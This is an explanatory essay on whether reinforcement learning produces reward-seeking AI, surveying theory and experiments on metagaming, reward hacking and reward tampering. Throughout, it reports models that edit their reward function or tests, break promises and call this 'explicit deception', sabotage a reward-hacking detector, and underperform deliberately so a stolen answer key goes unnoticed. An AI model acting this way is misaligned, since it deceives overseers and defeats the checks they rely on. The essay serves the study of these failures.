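Developers usually train language models with a policy-gradient method. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training then adjusts the network according to how well things went. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α for the size of the training steps, R for the total reward that followed the action a, and b for a baseline, such as the average reward. The last term is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable. Reward appears only as a multiplier that sets how far to move θ. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or contain a prediction of it.

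Suppose the warehouse agent delivers a parcel and gets a reward of 1 when the baseline is 0.7. Training strengthens whatever in the network led to the delivery. It would strengthen holding down the button in the same way, but only after the agent had held it down, however much reward that would bring. If the policy gives holding it down a probability of one in a billion at each step and training lasts a million steps, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the agent ever does it.

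What an agent learns can depend on what it happens to try first. The forum post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. The more often an agent already uses a strategy, the more chances that strategy has to earn reward, so training strengthens it further.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will probably not produce "reward optimizers". He uses the term for agents that reliably prefer reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

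In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because pressing the button changes how the AI thinks. The AI is presumably processing information about the trash while it tidies up, so each press strengthens its habits of recognising trash and picking it up. Later it learns that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about getting the button pressed.

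He adds that an AI that cares about tidying has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would train it to press the button more and then put away less trash. He thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not pursue reward. He points out that evolution selected for animals that passed on their genes, yet people don't make passing on their genes their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red objects. This shows that selection doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward, but the argument includes no estimate of how likely one is.

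Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner acknowledges several limits to the argument. In a note added in 2023, he restricts it to policy-gradient training without a model of the environment. He grants that if an agent already thinks "this will be rewarding", reward will strengthen that thought, and he calls this a path to wireheading. He also says he hasn't analysed what happens when developers begin with a pretrained language model. A footnote includes a remark by his colleague Quintin Pope that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone changing its values in ways it didn't like. An agent that cared only about tidying could therefore still seize the button,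 to protect that value rather than to get reward.

Language models pose a serious difficulty for the 2022 argument because they are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. To disprove this, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and try to influence the reward signal itself, not just hardcode the answers to a test.

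### Agents that plan for reward

Turner's conclusion is less likely to hold for the kind of agent that Cohen describes in the Hear This Idea interview, which predicts how much reward its actions will bring and chooses accordingly. Such an agent would press a button without any practice if it expected pressing to bring more reward than delivering parcels.

This is a good answer for agents with an explicit planner, and Turner largely agrees. He writes that AIXI would wirehead forever unless it had something like a constant reward function, but he doesn't think real training leads towards AIXI.

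Cohen and Turner differ on language models. Cohen describes ChatGPT as producing plausible text while also trying to get the reward it expects. On Turner's account, training with reward could have given the network good writing habits that work without any expectation of reward. A chatbot trained with a policy gradient has no separate component that compares predicted rewards before each word. Cohen's description would fit only if training had built something similar into the network itself, and the mathematics of policy gradients isn't enough to tell whether it has.

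### Selection across many tasks

Developers now train one model on many kinds of tasks. Learning to recognise trash helps with only a few of them, but working out what the grader will reward could help with nearly all. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, though he noted that wanting reward is only one of many motives that would produce the rewarded behaviour.

The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to explore how training could produce reward-seeking. It divides an agent's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds can improve with practice and eventually reach a perfect score. On a single task, reward-seeking can win out if it starts out more successful or improves faster. When there are more tasks, learning on one can also strengthen reward-seeking on the others.

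A simpler calculation shows why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose an agent reasons about the grader in one attempt out of 1,000, and succeeds 90% of the time when it does. Its other attempts succeed 60% of the time for the first ten rounds of training on each task, and 90% after that. If each round strengthens the two approaches in proportion to their success, the odds of reasoning about the grader grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per round. Over ten rounds on one task, they grow about 58-fold, which brings such reasoning to about 5% of attempts. If the agent then trains on a second task and the reasoning carries over fully, the odds grow about 3,300-fold in total, and the share reaches 77%.

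The simulations in *Physics of RL* assume less generous transfer but give a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start, if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the skills it competes with. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the agent do the task when it does think about reward. A commenter objects that reward-seeking might depend entirely on ordinary skill, in which case training would do little to favour it. For example, an agent that knows exactly what a grader wants from a proof still has to be able to prove theorems.

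Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a single, simple goal that works across all of training. But it also describes other goals that would do about as well, such as getting the reward that follows each action or being the model that the company eventually deploys. A patchwork of narrower motives could also earn high reward. Strong selection for reward therefore makes a reward-seeker more likely, but it could also produce an AI with one of these other motivations.

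### Reward for its own sake, or to protect another aim

An AI could also pursue reward because it wants something else. In a 2023 report on scheming by AIs, Joe Carlsmith distinguished terminal reward-seekers, which want reward for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which want it to protect another aim. An instrumental reward-seeker might, for example, expect its developers to retrain it if its reward were low. If the warehouse agent secretly wanted to fill the building with blue parcels, it might deliver every parcel correctly until nobody could change its programming.

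While the company is watching and training the agent, its behaviour doesn't reveal which motive it has:

| Situation | Agent that wants correct deliveries | Terminal reward-seeker | Instrumental reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor rewards correct deliveries | Delivers correctly | Delivers correctly | Delivers correctly |
| The company truthfully offers it the button, and will study what it does | Keeps delivering | Presses the button | Probably keeps delivering, to avoid retraining |
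| Nobody can reward or retrain it any longer | Keeps delivering | Hard to predict | Pursues its other aim |

The second row describes what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". Developers would give an AI real control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A terminal reward-seeker that cared only about its current reward should take the offer, even though this would expose it. But the AI may not believe the offer, and training it to behave well in such tests could teach it to distrust them.

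Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers also pose different dangers. A terminal reward-seeker has much the same motive as the agent in the earlier chapters, whereas an instrumental one may stop caring about the button once its other aim is secure. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs that care mainly about doing well in training and evaluations are safer in many ways than classic schemers, which are closer to the instrumental case. It still regards such AIs as a substantial concern, and says that the misalignment seen in current models is increasingly of this kind.

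### Reasoning about graders during training

OpenAI has looked for signs of these motives in o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, so researchers can read some of their reasoning. OpenAI studied checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) from reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training.

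OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as this training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning "metagaming" when it concerns mechanisms outside the story the task presents. For example, a model asked to fill in a company's safety log might wonder whether another language model will score how believable its entries are. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI hadn't trained it on such tests. In one set of tasks, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise there.

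Metagaming is limited evidence that a model pursues reward, because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. In one test, o3 metagamed more without misbehaving more. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to explain why reasoning about reward increased.

A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, tests whether o3 acts on this reasoning. The prompt asks for a number and specifies whether it should be odd or even, but an attached hint indicates that the opposite earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint did. It did so when the hint was labelled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but not when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying the hint. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming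 language known for being nearly unreadable.

The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called this misaligned and unwanted. When the prompt warned that a human would review any violation, its reasoning sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. One commenter thought that only a model close to a terminal reward-seeker would reveal itself so easily. The post's author disagreed, because an instrumental reward-seeker could reasonably expect that nobody would retrain it over a toy problem. He thinks nobody can yet tell which kind of reward-seeker the checkpoint was, if it was either.

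Safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. According to OpenAI, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a coding test that was impossible to pass honestly, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large fall in metagaming in the first test is hard to interpret, because the model could have stopped metagaming or just stopped writing it down.

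### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change the model's belief and measure the effect on its behaviour. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

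Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may be a poor way to change a model's belief, because a capable model might recognise a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, the model treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

They instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as made-up news articles, internal memos and academic papers. These described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The first documents covered style choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks around text.

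A model that learned that its grader liked double quotation marks might use them because it assumed that users liked them too. This happened in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it as well. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model:

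- The first copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones.
- The second copy learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.

They then give both copies the same programming tasks. The gap is

gap = (first copy's rate of double quotation marks) − (second copy's rate)

If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, which makes it easier to compare habits that start out very common or very rare.

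The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws on coding style. There were about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), on each authority's preference.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame its training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, this result makes the absolute size of a gap less trustworthy than a change in it.

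### What the method found in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, three style choices and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gaps in favour of the grader grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, which suggests that o3 hadn't just become more responsive to anything it read about authorities.

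They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of quotation marks. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor will grant it the necessary access only if it promises never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

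| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled what both authorities wanted, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

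The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect. This still supports the researchers' main worry, because the checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

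### What training in reward hacking changed

The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The models could pass these tasks by editing the tests, and both had learned to do so.

On short programming tasks with one of the style choices, Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. The difference fits Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster. It may also have arisen because the documents described an OpenAI grader, which was less relevant to Kimi.

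Training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about satisfying graders than how to edit tests. The documents didn't mention editing tests, and coding style is unrelated to it, so a model that had learned only that trick would have little reason to become so much more sensitive to a grader's taste in style. Turner's point that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it could explain why the model learned more, since working out how to fool a test involves thinking about the test.

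### How far to trust the measurements

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run of one family of models. The studies of metagaming and of the odd and even numbers used that same run, so they don't confirm the trend independently. However, OpenAI says that metagaming has also increased in more recent runs.

Højmark and colleagues list several other limits:

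- Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long projects on which reward-seeking would matter most.
- Training on the documents may have changed the models in ways other than the intended one.
- Documents about one authority may have been more convincing than those about another. This could distort the size of a gap, but not its growth between checkpoints that read the same documents.
- An authority that the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence a model more than the grader does.
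- The method took a lot of adjustment to work, so if it found nothing in a new model, the cause could be a poor set-up.

Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. The researchers checked these explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend. They are less sure that the method will work on future models, which might detect changes to their beliefs.

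### From pleasing the grader to seizing it

These experiments strongly suggest that training can produce models that care what their graders reward, but they don't show that it produces Turner's reward optimizer. A model that breaks its promise about the editing tool still completes the programming task, and a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, so neither test makes the model choose between reward and the task. The test with odd and even numbers comes closer, because the model has to disobey the instruction to earn the supposed reward, but it still only chooses an answer and doesn't tamper with the scoring.

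Whether a model that pleases its grader would also take control of the grader depends on what the model is pursuing. An author's reply to a comment on *Physics of RL* lists some possibilities. A model might consider what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is stored in a particular place in memory. A model that pursues the stored number has an obvious reason to tamper, but one that pursues what the grader wants does not, since the grader presumably doesn't want tampering.

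Training won't necessarily favour an AI that cares about its stored reward number. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an AI that wants a high reward number in its log files. If the AI edits the files without changing the reward used in training, the edit does nothing to strengthen the behaviour. But if it edits the number that the training algorithm uses, training will strengthen the tampering.

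Redwood Research expects developers would probably notice a reward-seeker before it became dangerous, for example because it accepted an offer made in an honest test or tried clumsily to control its reward. They would then have to choose between deploying a model they knew was misaligned, training away the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors. Training away the signs might leave them with an AI that gives up reward whenever taking it would get the AI replaced, which is much harder to detect.

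The damage a reward-seeker could do also depends on how long it thinks its current episode lasts. An episode is the stretch of work over which its actions share a reward. An AI that expects its reward as soon as it finishes one small program has little time to take over anything, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has as much reason to plan ahead as the far-sighted warehouse agent.

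## What experiments and training runs have shown about tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns to please its grader in small ways will go on to take over the grader. They started with an Anthropic language model similar to Claude 2, trained to be helpful but not to be honest or harmless. They then rewarded it on a series of tasks that allowed gradually worse forms of gaming. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work.

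In the final test, which was not part of the training, the model had access to what looked like the code for its own training, including the function that calculated its reward. It edited that function to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never edited the function in 100,000 attempts.

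Editing the reward function is tampering by any definition, but the model did it very rarely, and the edited number never reached a real training algorithm. The later tasks had also rewarded the model for editing a file that recorded its success, which is only slightly different from editing a file that calculated its success. The important result is that the model sometimes edited the reward function without ever having been rewarded for doing so. Retraining it to stop the milder gaming made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

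The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on reward hacks that did little harm also hacked more on tasks where hacking would do serious harm.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting made tampering much easier. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the tone of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements:

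- The model answers and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and the grade becomes its reward.
- The model grades itself in the same way, but its reward depends on how good the answer really is.
- The model gives no grade, and its reward again depends on the answer.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. Without self-grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20.

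The second arrangement, in which the grade doesn't set the reward, helps separate tampering from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the inflation would have occurred anyway. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, the excess was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the sums right, so a model can inflate its reward and still do the task.

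Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and the model did control the measurement that produced its reward. But it didn't have to break into anything, because the researchers had given it that control. High grades brought more reward, so training made them more common, whether or not the model understood why. The experiment is good evidence that training will push a model to raise its reward through a measurement it already controls, but it doesn't show that the model wanted reward.

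### Models that could rewrite their tests

A model needs to do rather more to cheat in the experiment that Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe. They trained two small models to solve programming problems and gave them permission to change the function that tested their solutions. A program that ran earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The instructions never suggested changing the tests. Wu and Tang also trained copies of both models without this permission, then gave every model the permission in a final exam:

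| Model | Could change the tests during training | Rewrote the tests in the exam | Solved problems when it couldn't rewrite the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

This is clear tampering, since the models replaced the program that produced their reward. The comparison also shows that training on programming problems alone didn't teach them to do this, and that they learned it when rewriting the tests increased their reward.

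The models didn't learn this straight away. In many early attempts, they rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked something, and the models' programs failed them. After about ten rounds of training, both models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. These were too hard for them, and after about 25 rounds they returned to replacing the tests, this time with tests that checked nothing.

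Wu and Tang found that whether a model went back to cheating depended on how much reward it got from honest work. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough to keep working honestly, while the weaker Llama model still went back to cheating. Both models went back to cheating sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards training. Similarly, the less reward the warehouse agent got from parcels, the sooner it could get more by looking for the button.

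They also examined the models' internal activity for signs of taking a shortcut, deceiving someone, and being evaluated. Activity linked to shortcuts was higher in a cheating attempt than in an honest one about 97% of the time. The signs of deception were much weaker. These models seem to have cheated opportunistically, without much of a plan to fool anybody, though models this small may not be capable of such a plan.

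The nonprofit EleutherAI had much less success in getting models to cheat. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to teach reward hacking to Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Yet in Wu and Tang's set-up, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model rewrote the tests in 75% of cases, most likely because the hack was much easier to find there.

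### Cheating learned in Anthropic's training environments

These experiments used tasks that researchers had set up for the purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew a model could cheat on. They told the model about several ways to cheat, through either made-up documents or a prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning. In the main runs they kept only problems that were hard to solve honestly, which made the model learn to cheat faster.

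Most of these cheats were tampering, because they interfered with the software that ran the tests so that it would report success. The researchers had supplied the idea, however. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried about 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released, showed no misbehaviour on the same tests.

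The model probably sabotaged the cheating detector because of what it had learned about the sort of system it was, rather than to protect its reward. An agent protecting its reward would have good reason to sabotage the detector, but this model received no reward for doing so and also misbehaved in ways that did nothing to protect its reward. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as readily but misbehaved elsewhere 75% to 90% less. The reward for cheating was the same, so the wider misbehaviour must have depended partly on what cheating meant in context.

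After ordinary safety training, in which people or models rate chat answers, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer that checked only the conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

### Tomato plants and a bucket

*Tomato Watering*, one of a set of small test worlds from 2017 called the AI Safety Gridworlds, tests whether an agent will fake what a sensor sees, as the warehouse agent does when it tapes a photograph over the camera. None of the studies above tested this. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it gets reward for the plants that appear watered. It can also use a bucket that makes every plant appear watered, even if the plants are dry.

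Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these worlds into text and ran four language models in them without any further training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| Model | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
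| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four received more reward than they had earned by watering, as we would expect if they used the bucket. But even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available reward, so it can't have made full use of the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao also left the goal and the reward out of the prompt to avoid giving the answer away, so a model could have wandered into the bucket without meaning to fake anything.

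The reverse happened in another world, which tests whether an agent will avoid a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well and seemed to accept interruption, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the square for an object to collect. When it was switched off, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Both good and bad scores in such small worlds are weak evidence about an agent's motives.

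Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. They left out the tomato world, so the results concern gaming. In *Boat Race*, an agent is meant to complete laps of a track but gets reward for crossing arrows along the way. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22 while their intended reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completed laps. The models had shown no such gap before training.

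The trained models had settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never found the better one. In a second world, where a shortcut is punished only if a supervisor is present, prompting the models to explore only delayed their settling on a strategy. The same tendency might sometimes prevent tampering, since a model that found an adequate honest strategy first might never try the bucket. These runs don't show whether that happens, because they didn't include such a case.

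### Answer keys and scoring code

Højmark and colleagues summarise two of Anthropic's system cards from 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader probably checked and adjusted their work to suit. The card for Claude Mythos describes a more serious case, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task. It then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

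The model broke a rule to get the answer key, but reading the key didn't change the scoring, so this was gaming rather than tampering. Its second decision, to give up some of its score to make discovery less likely, is more relevant to the risk of tampering. The warehouse agent might likewise keep delivering parcels so that nobody would look at its button. A system card can establish that the model did this, but not how often it would do it again.

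Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in checkpoints of o3. One checkpoint found a hidden scoring file and, without editing it, added an irrelevant piece of code to its own program because the file checked for it. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and acted to suit it in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have acted to suit the grader without mentioning it.

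Broader tests give lower rates for most models, though they usually count gaming and tampering together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models from four developers, on tasks where a model can skip a check, work out the answer from nearby information, or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) also found the lowest rates in Claude models. Across four pairs of open models, training in reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. This fits the evidence from o3 that reinforcement learning can make models pay more attention to their graders.

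The rates also depend on how researchers look for cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods, one that picked out runs with suspiciously high scores and another that used a second model to flag suspicious work. Both raised many false alarms, so METR's staff read the flagged runs. They found far more cheating when they also read other runs of the same tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Counting only the successful attempts would have understated how often the models tried to cheat.

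Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. Of 3,607 incidents, a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that misbehaves than one that doesn't, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents do these things. They suggest that users encounter test tampering in ordinary work.

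### The December 2026 results

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in its tests. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

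| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. A model that cheated in one of five runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. The table mostly compares companies, but it also includes some evidence of change over time. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

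Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a bad way to do the job, but it doesn't interfere with the reward process. The overall cheating rate therefore doesn't measure how often any model tampered. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

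Five months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported much less reassuring results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The two results are compatible because the institute used different models and a different kind of task, and because a model counts as having cheated even if it does so in only 1% of runs.

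### Less inclined to cheat, or better at predicting the checks

The low rates could mean that OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models less inclined to cheat. They could also mean that the models have become better at predicting what someone will check, and cheat only when they expect not to be caught. Both kinds of model would look the same in a test that someone checks.

Some of Gray Swan's scenarios support the first explanation. When an agent is clearing storage space, there is no obvious sign that it is being graded, so if it leaves the other team's file alone, it seems to be acting more from care than calculation. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so the models probably hadn't learned the right answers in training. But a model can recognise that it is probably being tested even if it hasn't seen that particular test before.

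The second explanation has more direct evidence, though from older models. The late o3 checkpoint was far more honest when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. Instructions can have a similarly large effect. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that in one version of a chess test, o3 tried to cheat in 72% of games, but in only 12% when the prompt told it not to. A developer could get a low cheating rate by teaching a model to assume that such an instruction always applies. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show what the model does when it thinks the instruction no longer applies.

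Neither explanation fits easily with experiments on groups of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested about 20,000 agents built on six leading models, on tasks where they could cheat to pass an automated check. This cheating was gaming rather than tampering. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. One example should not have had this effect if the agents were firmly disposed against cheating. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which a model trying only to pass the check had little reason to do. Imitation seems to matter as well, and tests of one agent at a time can't measure it.

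The cheating continued on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any earlier work. A low score on Gray Swan's test is therefore best read as evidence about single agents doing ordinary tasks. It would be much stronger evidence of a changed disposition if it stayed low when the models' beliefs about their graders changed. Researchers could check this by repeating Højmark and colleagues' method on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but nobody has published such a test.

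### What nobody has tested

In the experiments where models tampered often, the researchers had made the reward process easy to access or described how to cheat. EleutherAI's difficulties suggest that finding a way to reach the reward process can be the hardest part of tampering. A fairer test of the theory would give a capable model a long task, a real reward and a hidden route to the code that calculates the reward, then compare its behaviour with that of a copy whose route is blocked. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scoring program, had some of these features, but it was an accident and had no such comparison.

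No study has followed a model after it secured its reward, either, so the dispute over whether an agent that controls its reward would go idle or keep expanding still rests on argument. Wu and Tang's models controlled the score for one programming problem at a time and then moved on to the next. They had no future reward to protect, so they had no reason to guard the tests or gather computing power. ROME did gather computing power, but nobody has shown that this was connected with its reward.

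Researchers have also not varied how far ahead a model seeks reward, although the theory makes its clearest prediction there. If models reason as a reward maximiser would, those trained on longer episodes should be more likely to give up reward now to control it later. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes closest to testing this, by linking tasks into chains of different lengths. But a longer chain mainly gives a model more work and more chances to cheat, and its training may still have taught it to seek only the next score.

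## Agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Tampering with a reward function benefits an agent only if the altered function then scores its behaviour, as the rewritten tests did for Wu and Tang's models. A designer can remove this incentive by changing what the agent maximises. The warehouse agent could then know exactly how to rewrite its scoring program and still gain nothing by doing so. Most of these proposals exist mainly as mathematics, though researchers built neural-network versions of two in 2025 and 2026.

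### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem. He was designing Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code once they have proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such a program could swap its reward function for one that always returns the maximum. Schmidhuber's solution was to make the program judge every possible future by its current reward function.

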